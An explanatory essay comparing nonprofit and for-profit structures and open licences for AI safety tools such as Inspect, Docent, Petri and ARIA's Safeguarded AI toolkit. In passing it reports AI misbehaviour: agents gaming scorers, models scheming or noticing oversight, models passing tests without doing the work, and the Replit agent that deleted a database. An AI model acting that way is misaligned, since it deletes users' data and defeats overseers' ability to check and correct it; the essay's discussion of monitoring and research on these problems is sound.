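# Nonprofit and for-profit structures for building AI safety tools, and open licensing of what they build

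## Safety tools, the bodies that build them and the licences they use

Safety infrastructure is shared software for making artificial intelligence (AI) systems safer. It includes programs that run evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do), monitors that watch a model while it works, interpretability tools for examining the computations inside a model, and verification tools for checking claims about a system. Governments, charities and investor-backed companies all build such tools.

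Anyone who starts a project to build AI safety tools soon has to choose a legal form for the organisation, which determines who controls it and who may profit from it, and a licence, which sets the terms on which outsiders may use the software. People who care a lot about AI safety disagree about both choices. Part of their disagreement is about facts: whether investors divert safety work from its purpose, whether a licence can make users more careful, and how much money each choice could bring in.

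### Three tools in use in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, makes Inspect, a framework for testing large language models. According to the *Inspect* documentation, an evaluation has a dataset of questions with target answers, a solver that puts each question to the model, and a scorer that marks the reply. In the worked example, the model reads a short story about who was on a patio when a sweater was moved from a bucket to a pantry, then has to work out where one of the characters will look for it. A model also marks the answers, because they are free text.

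The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* dates the public release of the code to May 2024. The institute's package page, *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026), gives the licence as MIT, which lets people do almost anything with the code. The page also mentions more than 200 ready-made evaluations and lists ten releases in September 2026. The number of releases gives some idea of the upkeep.

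Docent, built by the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, analyses the transcripts of AI agents after a tool like Inspect has run them. An agent is a model that takes many steps on its own, such as running commands or editing files, and it can produce far more transcript than anyone has time to read. Transluce's *Welcome to Docent* says the service explains why an agent failed, or whether it succeeded by gaming the scorer. In a funding appeal from about the end of 2025, Transluce counted more than 25 organisations among Docent's users, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several independent safety groups, and put its earned revenue at about 20% of its funding.

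Docent's licence is less clear. DepScope, a site that collects data on software packages, lists the part that customers install on their own machines under Apache 2.0, another licence that allows almost any use. The main Docent repository is public, but as of August 2026 it had no licence label in Transluce's list of repositories, while several others did. It may still have a licence. Most people use the copy that Transluce hosts. In its documentation, Transluce describes running one's own copy as "not a generally supported path today" and invites enterprise buyers with sensitive data to arrange a private deployment.

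Silico is a commercial product from Goodfire, a San Francisco interpretability company that describes itself as a public benefit corporation, a type of company explained below. Researchers can use Silico to examine a neural network's internal representations, find the source of an unwanted behaviour and try to correct it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, a podcast interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer at the product's launch, gives the enterprise price as $1,000 per seat per month. Goodfire's custom research engagements are much more expensive and can cost seven figures. The company planned special prices and grants for safety researchers. Visitors can request access through Goodfire's product page, *Build AI models the way you write software*. The research firm Verdantix lists a macOS download for individual researchers and an enterprise version that runs on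 a customer's own infrastructure.

### Why markets under-supply safety tools

Software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to copy. Suppose a testing tool costs $500,000 a year to maintain and saves each of twenty laboratories $100,000 a year. Together the laboratories save $2 million, four times the cost, but none would pay for the tool alone, and each does best if the other nineteen pay. Economists call such a tool a public good because one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude people who have not paid.

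The maker can close the code and charge for access. At $30,000 per laboratory, the hypothetical tool would cover its costs, but a doctoral student without a budget would go without it, even though giving her a copy would cost nothing. Ideas are also harder to keep private than code. Once a team has published a method for catching deceptive behaviour, or merely shown that one works, a competitor can build its own version without helping to pay for the research.

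Safety tools also benefit many people who never use them. If a monitor stops an AI agent from doing serious damage, the people it would have harmed benefit, even though they would never have bought the monitor. The law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, describe AI safety as a giant negative externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. A laboratory deciding how much to spend on tools will count the harm to itself and its customers, but can leave out much of the harm to others.

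Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect, is a small example of the problem. In September 2025 the British organisation Arcadia Impact, which then managed the library, asked for $50,000 in bridge funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects directly. It named users including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the think tank RAND, METR (a nonprofit that tests frontier models) and AISI, which had been paying for the work under contract. Arcadia had asked to raise the team from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time staff to 3, but budget limits and a new tax requirement cut it to 1.2. It estimated that it needed at least 68 hours of engineering time to answer bug reports and code submissions promptly, but would have fewer than 45. Users did not trust the implementations and were running their own checks on the same tests, duplicating each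 other's work.

These figures come from the applicant's own appeal for money, which is not a neutral source. The response does support the diagnosis, though. Several donors together gave the $50,000, and one of them, Marius Hobbhahn, commented that the project deserved hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars from a large funder. The proposal mentions payment from only one of the users it names, AISI.

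The scope of this argument is disputed. *The case for AGI safety products* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence), a personal essay by a member of the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that businesses will pay for some safety tools because they want to know how their own agents fail. Its clearest example is monitoring. It adds that for-profit companies could also have built Inspect and Docent. If that is right, the shortage is worst in work that doesn't solve a pressing problem for a customer. According to the essay, this includes theoretical research and most governance work.

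### The legal forms

A nonprofit may earn money and pay its staff, but it may not distribute profits to owners or insiders. The main US type is the charity under section 501(c)(3) of the federal tax code. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. The table gives the usual rules for US forms under Delaware company law and US tax law, and for British forms under the law of England and Wales. An organisation's own constitution can add further rules.

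| Form | Who controls it | Who may receive profits | Can it sell shares? | Do donors get tax relief? | Assets on closure or sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US charity, 501(c)(3) | A board, which often chooses its own successors | Nobody; surpluses go back into the work | No | Yes | Stay in charitable use; a buyer must pay fair value, and the charity keeps the money |
| Fiscally sponsored project | Legally the sponsor's board; the project's staff run it day to day | Nobody | No | Yes, through the sponsor | Stay with the sponsor or pass to a suitable successor |
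| UK charity | Trustees | Nobody | No | Yes, through Gift Aid | Go to similar charitable purposes |
| UK community interest company (CIC) | Directors, who answer to members or shareholders | Shareholders, if it has any, up to a legal cap | Yes, if set up with shares | No | An "asset lock" keeps any surplus in community or charitable use |
| Ordinary company | Directors whom the shareholders elect | Shareholders | Yes | No | Go to shareholders once creditors have their money |
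| PBC | Directors whom the shareholders elect | Shareholders | Yes | No | Go to shareholders once creditors have their money |

The last two rows are nearly identical because a PBC differs from an ordinary company in its directors' duties, but hardly at all in who appoints them or who gets the money. McDonnell and Rozenshtein think this makes the form weak. Its safeguards are a statement of purpose, a duty to consider the public and some disclosure, and in their view a company can satisfy these while profit remains its real motive. The legal difference is smaller still because, as they note, directors of ordinary companies already have more freedom than people suppose. When safety and profit conflict, US law tends to favour shareholders' returns, but courts seldom second-guess a business judgement. How a company becomes a PBC, or stops being one, is covered later, in the case for mission-driven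 companies.

A charity has no shareholders who can sue a poor board or vote it out, and as McDonnell and Rozenshtein point out, a board that picks its own successors may be accountable to almost no one. In the United States, state attorneys general can step in, but they have many charities to watch. A charity also cannot offer investors a stake. McDonnell and Rozenshtein were writing about laboratories that train frontier models and have enormous computing bills. A team of five maintaining a test library needs investors much less.

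Projects often start under fiscal sponsorship. An existing charity takes in donations on the project's behalf, handles payroll and accounts, and keeps a percentage, 7% at one programme. The project gets tax-deductible donations without first setting up its own charity. Projects that leave sponsorship take different legal forms. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, began under a sponsor called BERI. According to its *Financial Transparency*, MATS is now an independent 501(c)(3) charity and the sole member of a British company limited by guarantee, a type of company with guarantors in place of shareholders. Apollo Research left sponsorship to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Founders can also combine forms, usually by putting a company under a charity's control.

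The table doesn't include government bodies such as AISI. AISI doesn't sell shares or rely on donors, but its budget depends on ministers, and this dependence has affected the maintainers of Inspect Evals.

### What the law protects, and what a licence is

Copyright arises automatically when someone writes code, and it bars others from copying, altering or distributing that code without permission. It covers the way a programmer has written a program but not the underlying idea, so someone who reads a paper about a monitoring method can write a monitor from scratch without infringing copyright.

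A patent covers the invention itself, so it binds even people who arrive at the same method independently. The inventor has to apply, show that the method is new and not obvious, and publish how it works. In return, the inventor gets a right that lasts about twenty years from filing. Countries differ on which software methods qualify.

Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not have it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner can sue over theft or breach of confidence but not over independent discovery, and protection ends once the information is public. A company that runs its tool as a hosted service can keep the code secret, since customers see only the results. Secrecy can also serve safety directly, because if a test's questions leak into a model's training data, the model may score well from memory and the test loses its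 value.

Of these rights, copyright matters most in software licensing, and AI may be making it easier to get around. In a "clean room" rewrite, one team describes what a program does and a second team writes new code from the description without seeing the original. This used to be slow and expensive. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in 2026 that coding agents had become "extraordinarily good" at a strange version of it, and asked whether they could rewrite open-source code so that its licence no longer applied. If they can, any condition that rests on copyright alone becomes cheaper to avoid.

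A licence is permission from the rights holder to do something that would otherwise infringe their rights. Without one, people can read code in a public repository, but the author keeps the rights to copy and adapt it. Licences range from very restrictive to very permissive.

Closed software is the most restrictive option. The owner keeps the source code private and charges for use of the software. Source-available licences are slightly less restrictive. Sijbrandij and Meeker (2026) present one in *OCV’s new source available license is a simple alternative to closed-source licenses*. Anyone may read, modify and test the code, and publish modifications, but must sign a commercial agreement before using it in production. Sijbrandij and Meeker wrote the licence for open-core businesses, which give away a basic product and sell closed additions or services.

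A use-restricted licence is a public licence that forbids listed uses and allows the rest. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) forbid uses their drafters consider harmful. Restrictions can also have a commercial motive. Herman, the developer who runs the blogging platform Bear, took the MIT licence and added a ban on offering the software as a hosted service, because he did not want competitors to copy his product and resell it. These restrictions usually need a flow-down clause, which requires each user to pass them on to the next. A safety-conditioned licence is similar, but is open to anyone who follows stated safety practices, such as testing models before release or admitting outside auditors.

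Copyleft licences allow every use but impose conditions on sharing. The best-known, the GNU General Public License, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to release its source code on the same terms. A firm that only runs the program on its own servers isn't distributing it, so this requirement doesn't apply. The Affero version (AGPL) extends the requirement to anyone who offers a modified version over a network. Herman considered the AGPL but decided against it because a competitor could comply with it and still compete with him.

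Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 let users put the code into a closed product and sell it, as long as they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Apache 2.0 also gives users permission to use the contributors' patents, but anyone who sues over patents in the software loses that permission.

### The Open Source Definition

The Open Source Initiative, a US nonprofit that reviews licences, calls a licence open source only if it meets the ten criteria of its Open Source Definition. Many programmers use the term more loosely, for any code they can read. Both copyleft and permissive licences can meet the definition. Its fifth criterion bans discrimination against any person or group. The sixth bans restrictions on fields of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples.

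Safety conditions in a licence can conflict with the open-source clauses that forbid discrimination against groups or fields of endeavour. A licence that lets a laboratory use a monitoring tool only if outside auditors have examined its models gives unaudited laboratories fewer rights than everyone else. Barring the tool from work on autonomous weapons excludes a field of endeavour.

The audit condition restricts who may run the software, which the definition does not let the author do. This is true even though any laboratory is free to get an audit and the condition excludes nobody in particular. Copyleft also sets conditions on conduct, but they govern how people pass the software on, and anyone may run it for any purpose.

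Developers can legally write such a licence. The definition is a private standard for a label, and some developers have chosen a different label. Willison welcomed the Fair Source initiative, which gives companies more protection for their business models, partly because its backers kept their term separate from "open source". Whether a safety tool loses users by giving up the label is a practical question that matters a great deal in the argument over conditions.

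### Choosing a form and a licence separately

People tend to pair nonprofits with open code and companies with closed code. The pairing is common, but nothing requires it.

Inspect Evals fits the expected pattern for a nonprofit. New maintainers have taken over since the 2025 appeal, and Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), released on 23 November, lists a London-based nonprofit as the body in charge. The library is open to use, but the maintainers now accept code only from contributors they have approved in advance. An open licence gives people rights over the code but doesn't require maintainers to accept their changes. Silico, which has investors and charges per seat, fits the expected pattern for a company.

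Langfuse, an exception to this pattern, is a company whose software helps developers monitor and evaluate applications built on language models. In June 2025 Clemens, Marc and Max (2025) announced that the company was putting all its product features under the MIT licence, including automated grading by a model and queues for human reviewers. They gave a generous reason and a business one, which was that wider use would bring feedback on what to build next.

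Docent is the nearest example of a closed tool from a nonprofit, though an imperfect one. Transluce runs it mainly as a hosted service and arranges private copies case by case, as a software company might, but it also publishes code and describes its tools as open source. Day to day, Docent's users get access to a service, whatever the repository's licence turns out to be.

Petri is a toolbox in which one model plays out test scenarios with a second, and a third scores the transcripts for deception and other worrying behaviour. Anthropic, a PBC that trains frontier models, released it as open source in October 2025 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on evaluations, in May 2026. The Rundown AI, a news site, lists the current licence as MIT. Anthropic said the transfer would keep Petri independent of any AI laboratory, so that others would accept its results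 as neutral. The code was already open under Anthropic, so openness alone was evidently not enough to secure that trust.

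## The case for building safety tools in nonprofits

When Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, it was counting on outsiders to trust the tool's results more once a nonprofit ran it. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann set out a theory of that kind of trust in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), and *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, a law review article from December 2025, still calls his theory the leading economic explanation of why nonprofits exist.

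Hansmann's theory of contract failure concerns buyers who cannot judge what they are paying for. Parents who pay a nursery in advance will struggle to tell whether the owner later hires cheaper and less competent staff, and no contract can define good care precisely enough for a court to enforce it. An owner who lowers the quality of care keeps the money saved, whereas the managers of a nonprofit can't pay it out to themselves. They therefore have less to gain from lowering quality, and parents who know this may prefer a nonprofit.

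Poor quality can also be hard to spot in a safety tool. For example, a monitor might be meant to raise an alarm when an AI agent does something dangerous. If dangerous actions are rare, a good monitor and a useless one can both go months without raising an alarm, and the customer can't tell which she has bought. Publishing the code helps only people with the time and skill to check it. The code for Inspect Evals was open, but its users still ran their own checks.

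### What a manager gains by cutting a corner

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001) turned the idea into a simple model in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*. A founder picks a legal form, sells the product at an agreed price, and then decides how good to make it. A court can't verify the quality, so buyers have no remedy if it is poor. The founder of a company takes whatever is left after costs as income, while the founder of a nonprofit has to spend it inside the organisation, on perks such as nicer offices or longer holidays. Perks are worth less to her than cash, because she could spend cash on the perks she wanted and keep the rest. Shoddy work also harms both founders in a non-financial way, which may be a bad conscience or a damaged reputation.

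Suppose that skipping a hidden test of a safety tool saves 100, that the manager values 100 spent on perks at 30, and that her guilt over skipping the test would be as bad for her as losing 50.

| | Owner of a company | Manager of a nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her of the 100 saved | 100, in cash | 30, in perks |
| Cost to her conscience | 50 | 50 |
| Net result of skipping the test | Gains 50 | Loses 20 |
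| Decision | Skips it | Runs it |

The legal form changes the decision only for someone whose guilt over skipping the test would be between 30 and 100. With less guilt, she would skip the test in either organisation, and with more, she would run it in either.

The general version, in which quality can vary by degrees, works the same way. Let *b* be how much lowering quality by one unit troubles the founder's conscience, measured in pounds, *c′(q)* the money she saves by doing so, and *d* the value to her of one pound's worth of perks. A company's founder chooses the quality at which *c′(q) = b*, and a nonprofit's founder chooses the quality at which *d × c′(q) = b*. Each further improvement costs more than the one before, and *d* is less than 1, so the nonprofit ends up with higher quality. If *d* is 0.3, its founder keeps improving the product until the next improvement costs more than three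 times as much as the one at which the company's founder stopped.

Glaeser and Shleifer argue that even a founder who cares mainly about money may choose to run a nonprofit, because buyers expect a company to be tempted to skip the test and so pay it less. Suppose the tool costs 200 to make without the test and 300 with it, and buyers would pay 400 for a tool they believed to be tested. If buyers pay a company 150 less, its founder collects 250, spends 200 and feels guilt equivalent to losing the remaining 50, which leaves her with nothing. The founder of a nonprofit collects the full 400, spends 300, and turns the remaining 100 into perks worth 30 to her. In this example, the founder does better with a nonprofit whenever the discount is above 120.

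A nonprofit is less attractive to a founder when the product is very profitable. If buyers would pay 800 for the tested tool, the nonprofit's surplus rises to 500, but its founder can enjoy that only as perks worth 150 to her. She would prefer the nonprofit only if buyers took more than 400 off the company's price. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore expect few very profitable firms to be nonprofits. The case for nonprofits fits safety infrastructure fairly well, since much of it benefits people who will never pay for it, but is weaker for a commercial monitor with a large market.

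The argument also holds only if the founder can't charge the higher price as a nonprofit, then convert to a company and keep the money. In 2001 Glaeser and Shleifer thought US law made a founder's promise not to do this fairly credible, though they acknowledged some abuses among hospitals that had converted.

In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the case for nonprofits is stronger when the money comes from donors. A donation to a company's general funds makes its owner richer but doesn't change what she gains from lowering quality a little further. In a nonprofit, each extra perk is worth less to the manager than the one before, so a manager whose organisation already has plenty of money gains less from lowering quality to get more. Donors in the model reduce their gifts one-for-one as the nonprofit's other income rises, because a rich nonprofit already has little reason to lower quality. That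 would be a problem for a nonprofit such as Transluce, which might hope that its sales would add to its donations. Real donors probably don't adjust their gifts so exactly. Glaeser and Shleifer cite some evidence that sales and donations replace each other, but also research in which government money only partly displaces private gifts.

### Doubts about the theory

Buyers can also protect themselves by relying on a seller's reputation, switching to a competitor, or asking someone independent to check the goods. Glaeser and Shleifer think these protections are usually enough, and that a nonprofit is needed only where cheating would be both easy and very harmful. They suggest this is why there are nonprofit hospitals but few nonprofit doctors, since a patient can more easily change doctors or get a second opinion. They also discuss diamonds, which ordinary companies sell without much trouble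 because the Gemological Institute of America certifies them. The institute is itself a nonprofit, presumably to assure buyers that sellers cannot easily corrupt it. By the same reasoning, a company could sell a safety monitor as long as a nonprofit tested it.

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, an article in the *Michigan Law Review*, argues that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits that serve donors but not those that serve customers. A developer that buys a test of its own model may not want the strictest one available, because a bad result could delay a release. The people who most want a strict test are outsiders the model might harm, and they aren't buying one, but a donor can pay for it on their behalf. The theory therefore supports an evaluator funded by donations better than one that depends on fees from the companies it evaluates, even if both are nonprofits.

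*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) challenges the economics more directly, arguing that comparing the two managers' gains, as the table above does, is the wrong method. Each manager will do whatever suits her best, and poor quality saves effort as well as money. Suppose running the hidden test also takes a tedious week that the manager would pay 40 to avoid. Skipping the test now gives the nonprofit manager 30 in perks and 40 in leisure at a cost of 50, which leaves her 20 ahead, so she skips it. The article adds that dishonest people can adopt the nonprofit form too, and that the inefficient ones give up the least by doing so, because they would have made little profit anyway.

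I would not follow the article all the way, but it does damage the claim that the form is a reliable signal of quality.

Any given manager, though, would still make only 30 by skipping the test at a nonprofit, compared with 100 at a for-profit. People who found safety nonprofits may well have stronger consciences than most, but outsiders can't see that or infer it from the legal form alone.

Nonprofits can also come to serve their own staff. Glaeser (2002), in *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, argued that weak oversight lets many of them come to resemble workers' cooperatives. He found signs of this in hospitals, museums, universities and churches, where elite workers had gained a lot of control, although all four still did their basic jobs reasonably well. He thought competition probably kept them from neglecting those jobs. A nonprofit that gives its tool away faces less competition,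 and its senior researchers may prefer writing a new paper to spending a month fixing bugs. The evidence on ownership, covered later, addresses whether nonprofits deliver better quality.

### Funders compared with customers

A more practical argument for nonprofits is that funders distort a nonprofit's aims only slightly, far less than customers distort a company's. A nonprofit has to please its funders, but funders of AI safety usually want to improve the world too, so they mostly pull its work towards what they think would help. Customers usually want to solve an immediate problem of their own, and a company that follows them can end up doing work that has little to do with safety.

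People who favor nonprofits accept that a company may raise far more money. They care more about direction than speed, because a large budget doesn't help if the work doesn't make AI safer, and people in this field can easily believe they are helping while they make things worse. They advise trying a nonprofit first, but make an exception for expensive work that only a handful of funders could support. If those funders have all said no, a company may be the only option left, and its founders should then work hard to protect their original goal.

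The reply is that seeking grants also rewards the wrong work. Funders seldom use the tools they pay for. They judge applicants largely by proposals and reports, in which a new research idea tends to look better than another year of maintenance. Inspect Evals struggled to pay for maintenance. A customer with a broken tool can complain and then cancel, whereas donors, as Glaeser and Shleifer point out, can't take their money back. A small number of funders can also all undervalue the same kind of research, which gives every nonprofit that depends on them a reason to neglect it.

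"Slightly" and "massively" are judgements that no measurement supports, and the right comparison probably depends on the tool. A business that wants to stop its agents from deleting the wrong files has much the same interest in a good monitor as a safety researcher does. A developer has much less interest in a test that could delay a profitable model, so a funder with no stake in the release seems better placed to pay for that kind of test.

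### ARIA's search for a single nonprofit

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the British Parliament created to fund ambitious research, took the case for nonprofits seriously enough to make nonprofit status a condition of a large award. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to get useful work out of powerful AI without having to trust it. Experts would write a mathematical model of, say, an electricity grid and specify precisely what counts as safe. A powerful AI system, kept in a secure facility, would then design a controller for the grid and prove that the controller met the safety requirement. A separate program would check the proof.

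ARIA divided the work into technical areas. Technical Area 1 was for building the open-source tools for writing the models and checking the proofs. Technical Area 2 was for adapting frontier AI models to do the modelling, reasoning and design, and ARIA wanted one nonprofit to do all the work in that area. ARIA had published this plan by August 2024 in its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024). The nonprofit's staff would work in a secure environment, much of their research would stay private by default, and ARIA expected them to protect most patentable inventions as trade secrets.

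ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the April call for a preliminary phase, explains that people could misuse the results if the research succeeded, so the organisation doing it would need a careful process for deciding whether to release model weights, publications or commercial licences. ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months planning such an organisation. Teams could spend some of the money on legal advice about incorporation. ARIA also warned that it might fund nobody in the main phase if no plan gave it enough confidence.

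ARIA followed with the main call in June 2025, in another document titled *Safeguarded AI* (2025). A single UK-based nonprofit would receive £18 million for work from early 2026 to the end of 2027. For-profit companies could not apply, nor could universities that planned to host the work directly. ARIA explained in a footnote that it did not expect either to meet its standards for governance and security, but it offered no evidence for this.

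ARIA excluded universities even though most British universities are charities, so it evidently didn't think that a ban on distributing profits was enough. It wanted a board whose only mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. A company or university could still take part by setting up an affiliated nonprofit. The affiliate could share a brand, staff and money with its parent, but it needed its own board and a separate legal structure.

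Applicants also had to show that other funders had committed at least £3.6 million, 20% of the award, though these commitments could be conditional on ARIA's decision. Their proposals could include up to ten pages on the technical questions and up to 40 on the organisational ones.

Those organisational questions seem aimed at the ways a nonprofit can go wrong. ARIA asked which legal form would stop future profits from compromising the mission, and suggested several, including a charitable foundation and a community interest company without shareholders. It asked how the founders would make features such as nonprofit status as hard as possible to change later. It also asked how the organisation would choose and replace board members, and what incentive they would have to do their job properly. Applicants had to explain how they would pay for computing power without weakening the board.

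ARIA asked applicants what kind of economic return the organisation would seek, if any, and how this would fit with its nonprofit status. It also asked when the organisation would patent an invention, keep it secret or release it in the public interest, and what licences it would use. Applicants also had to say how they would keep the technology from ever leaving the organisation and its mission through a restructuring, a spin-off, a successor body or an exclusive licence to somebody else. Exclusive licences matter because a nonprofit can use them to give a company control of everything valuable it has made without changing its charter.

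ARIA said in the April call that it had no preferred answers to most of these questions. Its requirements are still a useful checklist for founders because they treat nonprofit status as one safeguard among several.

### Why ARIA cancelled the award

ARIA never made the award. It explained why in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview with the programme director, David Dalrymple, dated 28 November 2025. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected when he designed the programme. He now thought that other people's models would soon have many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team was worth much less than before.

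Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select nobody. The agency's chief technology officer replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

The decision is therefore very weak evidence about whether a nonprofit was the right form. The same forecast about frontier models would have undermined the case for paying a company to do this research. ARIA did not report that the applicants had poor governance plans, that they had failed to find the £3.6 million, or that a company would have done better.

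When ARIA later redirected the programme's applications work towards cybersecurity, it explained on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved an earlier hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. If developers do make it available, a nonprofit has less to protect through tight control, which weakens the argument for secrecy that shaped the original call. ARIA did not give this as a reason for cancelling the £18 million award.

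The episode also shows the risk of depending on one funder. Several teams had spent months designing an organisation around ARIA's questions, but the agency ended the competition because its view of the technology had changed, regardless of how good their designs were. A company that loses a big customer can try to sell its product to someone else, but there are few other buyers for a 40-page governance plan.

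### The open-source toolkit

ARIA moved the £18 million to Technical Area 1, which covers the open-source tools. Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became a technical adviser. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised programme thesis of May 2026, gives a second reason for the new direction: governments had become less likely to agree soon that powerful AI should operate only behind mathematical safeguards.

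The toolkit is for formal verification, which means proving that a program meets a stated requirement in every possible case, whereas ordinary testing tries only some cases. AI agents would write the code and the proof, and a small trusted program would check the proof. People would concentrate on whether the requirement was the right one. Dalrymple had in mind, as a first demonstration, a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and other infrastructure that now communicates over the internet.

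He also wanted frontier AI companies to train their models with the tools. AI models sometimes learn to pass a set of tests without doing the job properly, and a proof checker is much harder to fool because the proof has to cover every case. This is partly why ARIA plans to release the toolkit as open source. The agency had planned to keep Technical Area 2's work secret because wide use might be dangerous, but the toolkit becomes more valuable as more developers use it.

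Work on the toolkit continued after the cancellation. ARIA said that the existing teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives, and according to Ammann, the tooling work was fully funded by May 2026. Companies do some of this work. In *Safeguarded AI*, Vilkinsons (2026) says that his start-up, HASH, leads the part on how people and AI agents work together. ARIA's latest cybersecurity call is open to companies as well as universities and nonprofits, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in November 2026. The call pays teams to build critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, and brings in a separate team to attack the results. ARIA's ban on companies therefore applied to one especially sensitive piece of research, not to safety tools in general.

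Maintenance of the toolkit remains unresolved. Under the original timetable in the June 2025 call, the Technical Area 2 nonprofit would have taken over the code in August or September 2027, once the teams building it had finished. That nonprofit will not exist, and the programme is due to end a few months after the planned handover. Open-source code can outlast its funding, but the experience of Inspect Evals suggests that somebody will need to pay for the upkeep.

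### METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities

Dalrymple told ARIA that he based his view of AI progress partly on METR's measurements. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the time a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put it at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Ammann links to *Time Horizon 1.1* in explaining why ARIA moved its £18 million.

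Few people who rely on these figures could reproduce them, so most have to trust METR to get them right. In March 2026 METR published a correction, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, that lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20%. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. A company selling the same measurements would have had a financial reason to keep quiet about both problems, though it might have disclosed them anyway to protect its reputation, particularly if its customers could switch to a rival evaluator.

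## The case for building safety tools in mission-driven companies

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, thinks that the customers for some safety tools will push a company's work in a useful direction, while people who favour nonprofits expect paying customers to pull it away from safety. Apollo studies whether AI models scheme, which means covertly pursuing goals their developers didn't intend. Hobbhahn published his argument, *The case for AGI safety products*, in January 2026, alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC). He was defending a choice he had just made, but he also wrote at length about how it could go wrong.

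Hobbhahn uses "AGI" to mean AI that can do safety research on its own, including projects that would take a human expert six months or more. An AGI safety product makes such systems safer and makes a profit. Improving the product for customers should also make it work better on the most advanced AI; otherwise, the company will spend its time on the wrong work. Hobbhahn thinks several kinds of tool could qualify: evaluation software, monitors for AI agents, interpretability tools, computer security, and red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

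### Whether today's lessons carry over

Hobbhahn says his case depends almost entirely on the premise that what a company learns from today's products will carry over to the far more capable systems he worries about. If too little carries over, he thinks turning research into a product is a distraction.

He expects lessons to last because he thinks AGI will be a scaled-up version of current models, which learn first from huge amounts of data and then by trial and error on long tasks. He allows for breakthroughs in memory and continual learning but doesn't expect them to change the basic approach. Evaluation software needs little change between types of model, and security measures depend more on what a system can access than on how it works inside. Even if later models stop reasoning in readable English, he expects the code they exchange with other software to stay readable for longer.

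Hobbhahn also expects work on common problems to help with rare ones. Few businesses are trying to detect scheming models, but many worry about agents that leak private data. Once a team has a well-calibrated monitor for leaks, he thinks it can easily adapt the monitor to other failures. Controls that stop a dishonest employee from opening certain files would also hinder a misaligned model. Common problems supply many more examples too, so a team can improve its methods faster. He thinks the overlap between common and rare problems has grown since late 2024, when researchers began to see "baby versions" of failures that theorists had predicted. Ordinary users have also encountered a few, and he gives the example of the Replit coding agent that deleted a database.

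Hobbhahn accepts that anyone who thinks AGI safety is mainly waiting for new theory should reject his argument.

Apollo's later work gives the premise mixed support. In *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), Apollo wrote that tests of current models can't show what the next generation will do. It said its researchers on scheming now put studying how scheming arises ahead of such tests. Apollo also expected misbehaviour to become harder to detect as models get better at noticing oversight. According to Apollo Research's *Our blog*, Hobbhahn told the US Senate that tools for detecting misaligned AI were degrading.

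Software for running tests can stay useful after old test results go out of date, so Hobbhahn could still be right about tools. But a monitor that degrades needs constant research to keep it working, and a customer may see no reason to pay for that research until the monitor has missed something.

### Money for automated research

Hobbhahn's case for investors begins with his expectation that safety teams will build systems that design, run and improve their own tests with little human help. A team with such a system could do more research just by buying more computing power. He thought it would be possible to spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027.

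Charitable funders could pay for the computing, and Hobbhahn wants them to support research that has no business case. He guesses that venture capital moves much faster on average, and he thinks speed matters once a method has worked on a small scale. But investors will expect the computing to produce something they can sell, so their money helps most when the research and the product use the same automated system.

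He also expects demand to grow as AI takes over more of the economy, because people will need tools to oversee it. Spending on computer security is about 5–10% of IT spending, and he thinks AI safety could become a similarly large market, or a much smaller one if alignment turns out to be easy. He argues that companies and governments have had the most influence in almost every field and that nonprofits rarely have, so he wants people who care about extreme risks to run the leading safety companies.

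### Work that doesn't suit a company

Hobbhahn doesn't want every safety project to become a company. He thinks having customers would actively harm theoretical research, because the lack of a clear business case would force the team to work on something else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Alignment Research Center are his examples of organisations that should probably stay nonprofits. Most governance work is also a poor fit. A consultancy could help companies improve their internal rules, but he thinks such work is too hard to turn into a product. Other research might earn a modest profit but never grow enough to interest investors. That could suit a nonprofit, a small consultancy or a loss-making division of a larger organisation.

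Even a suitable project can drift away from safety work. A company might start by selling safety evaluations to AI laboratories, then find that the laboratories will pay more for capability tests or for environments for training their models. Or it might find too few laboratories to support it and start making products for ordinary businesses, without asking whether the work still helps with advanced AI. Each step will have a plausible excuse, such as that the extra income will eventually fund more safety work. Hobbhahn admits that he worries about this kind of motivated reasoning in himself.

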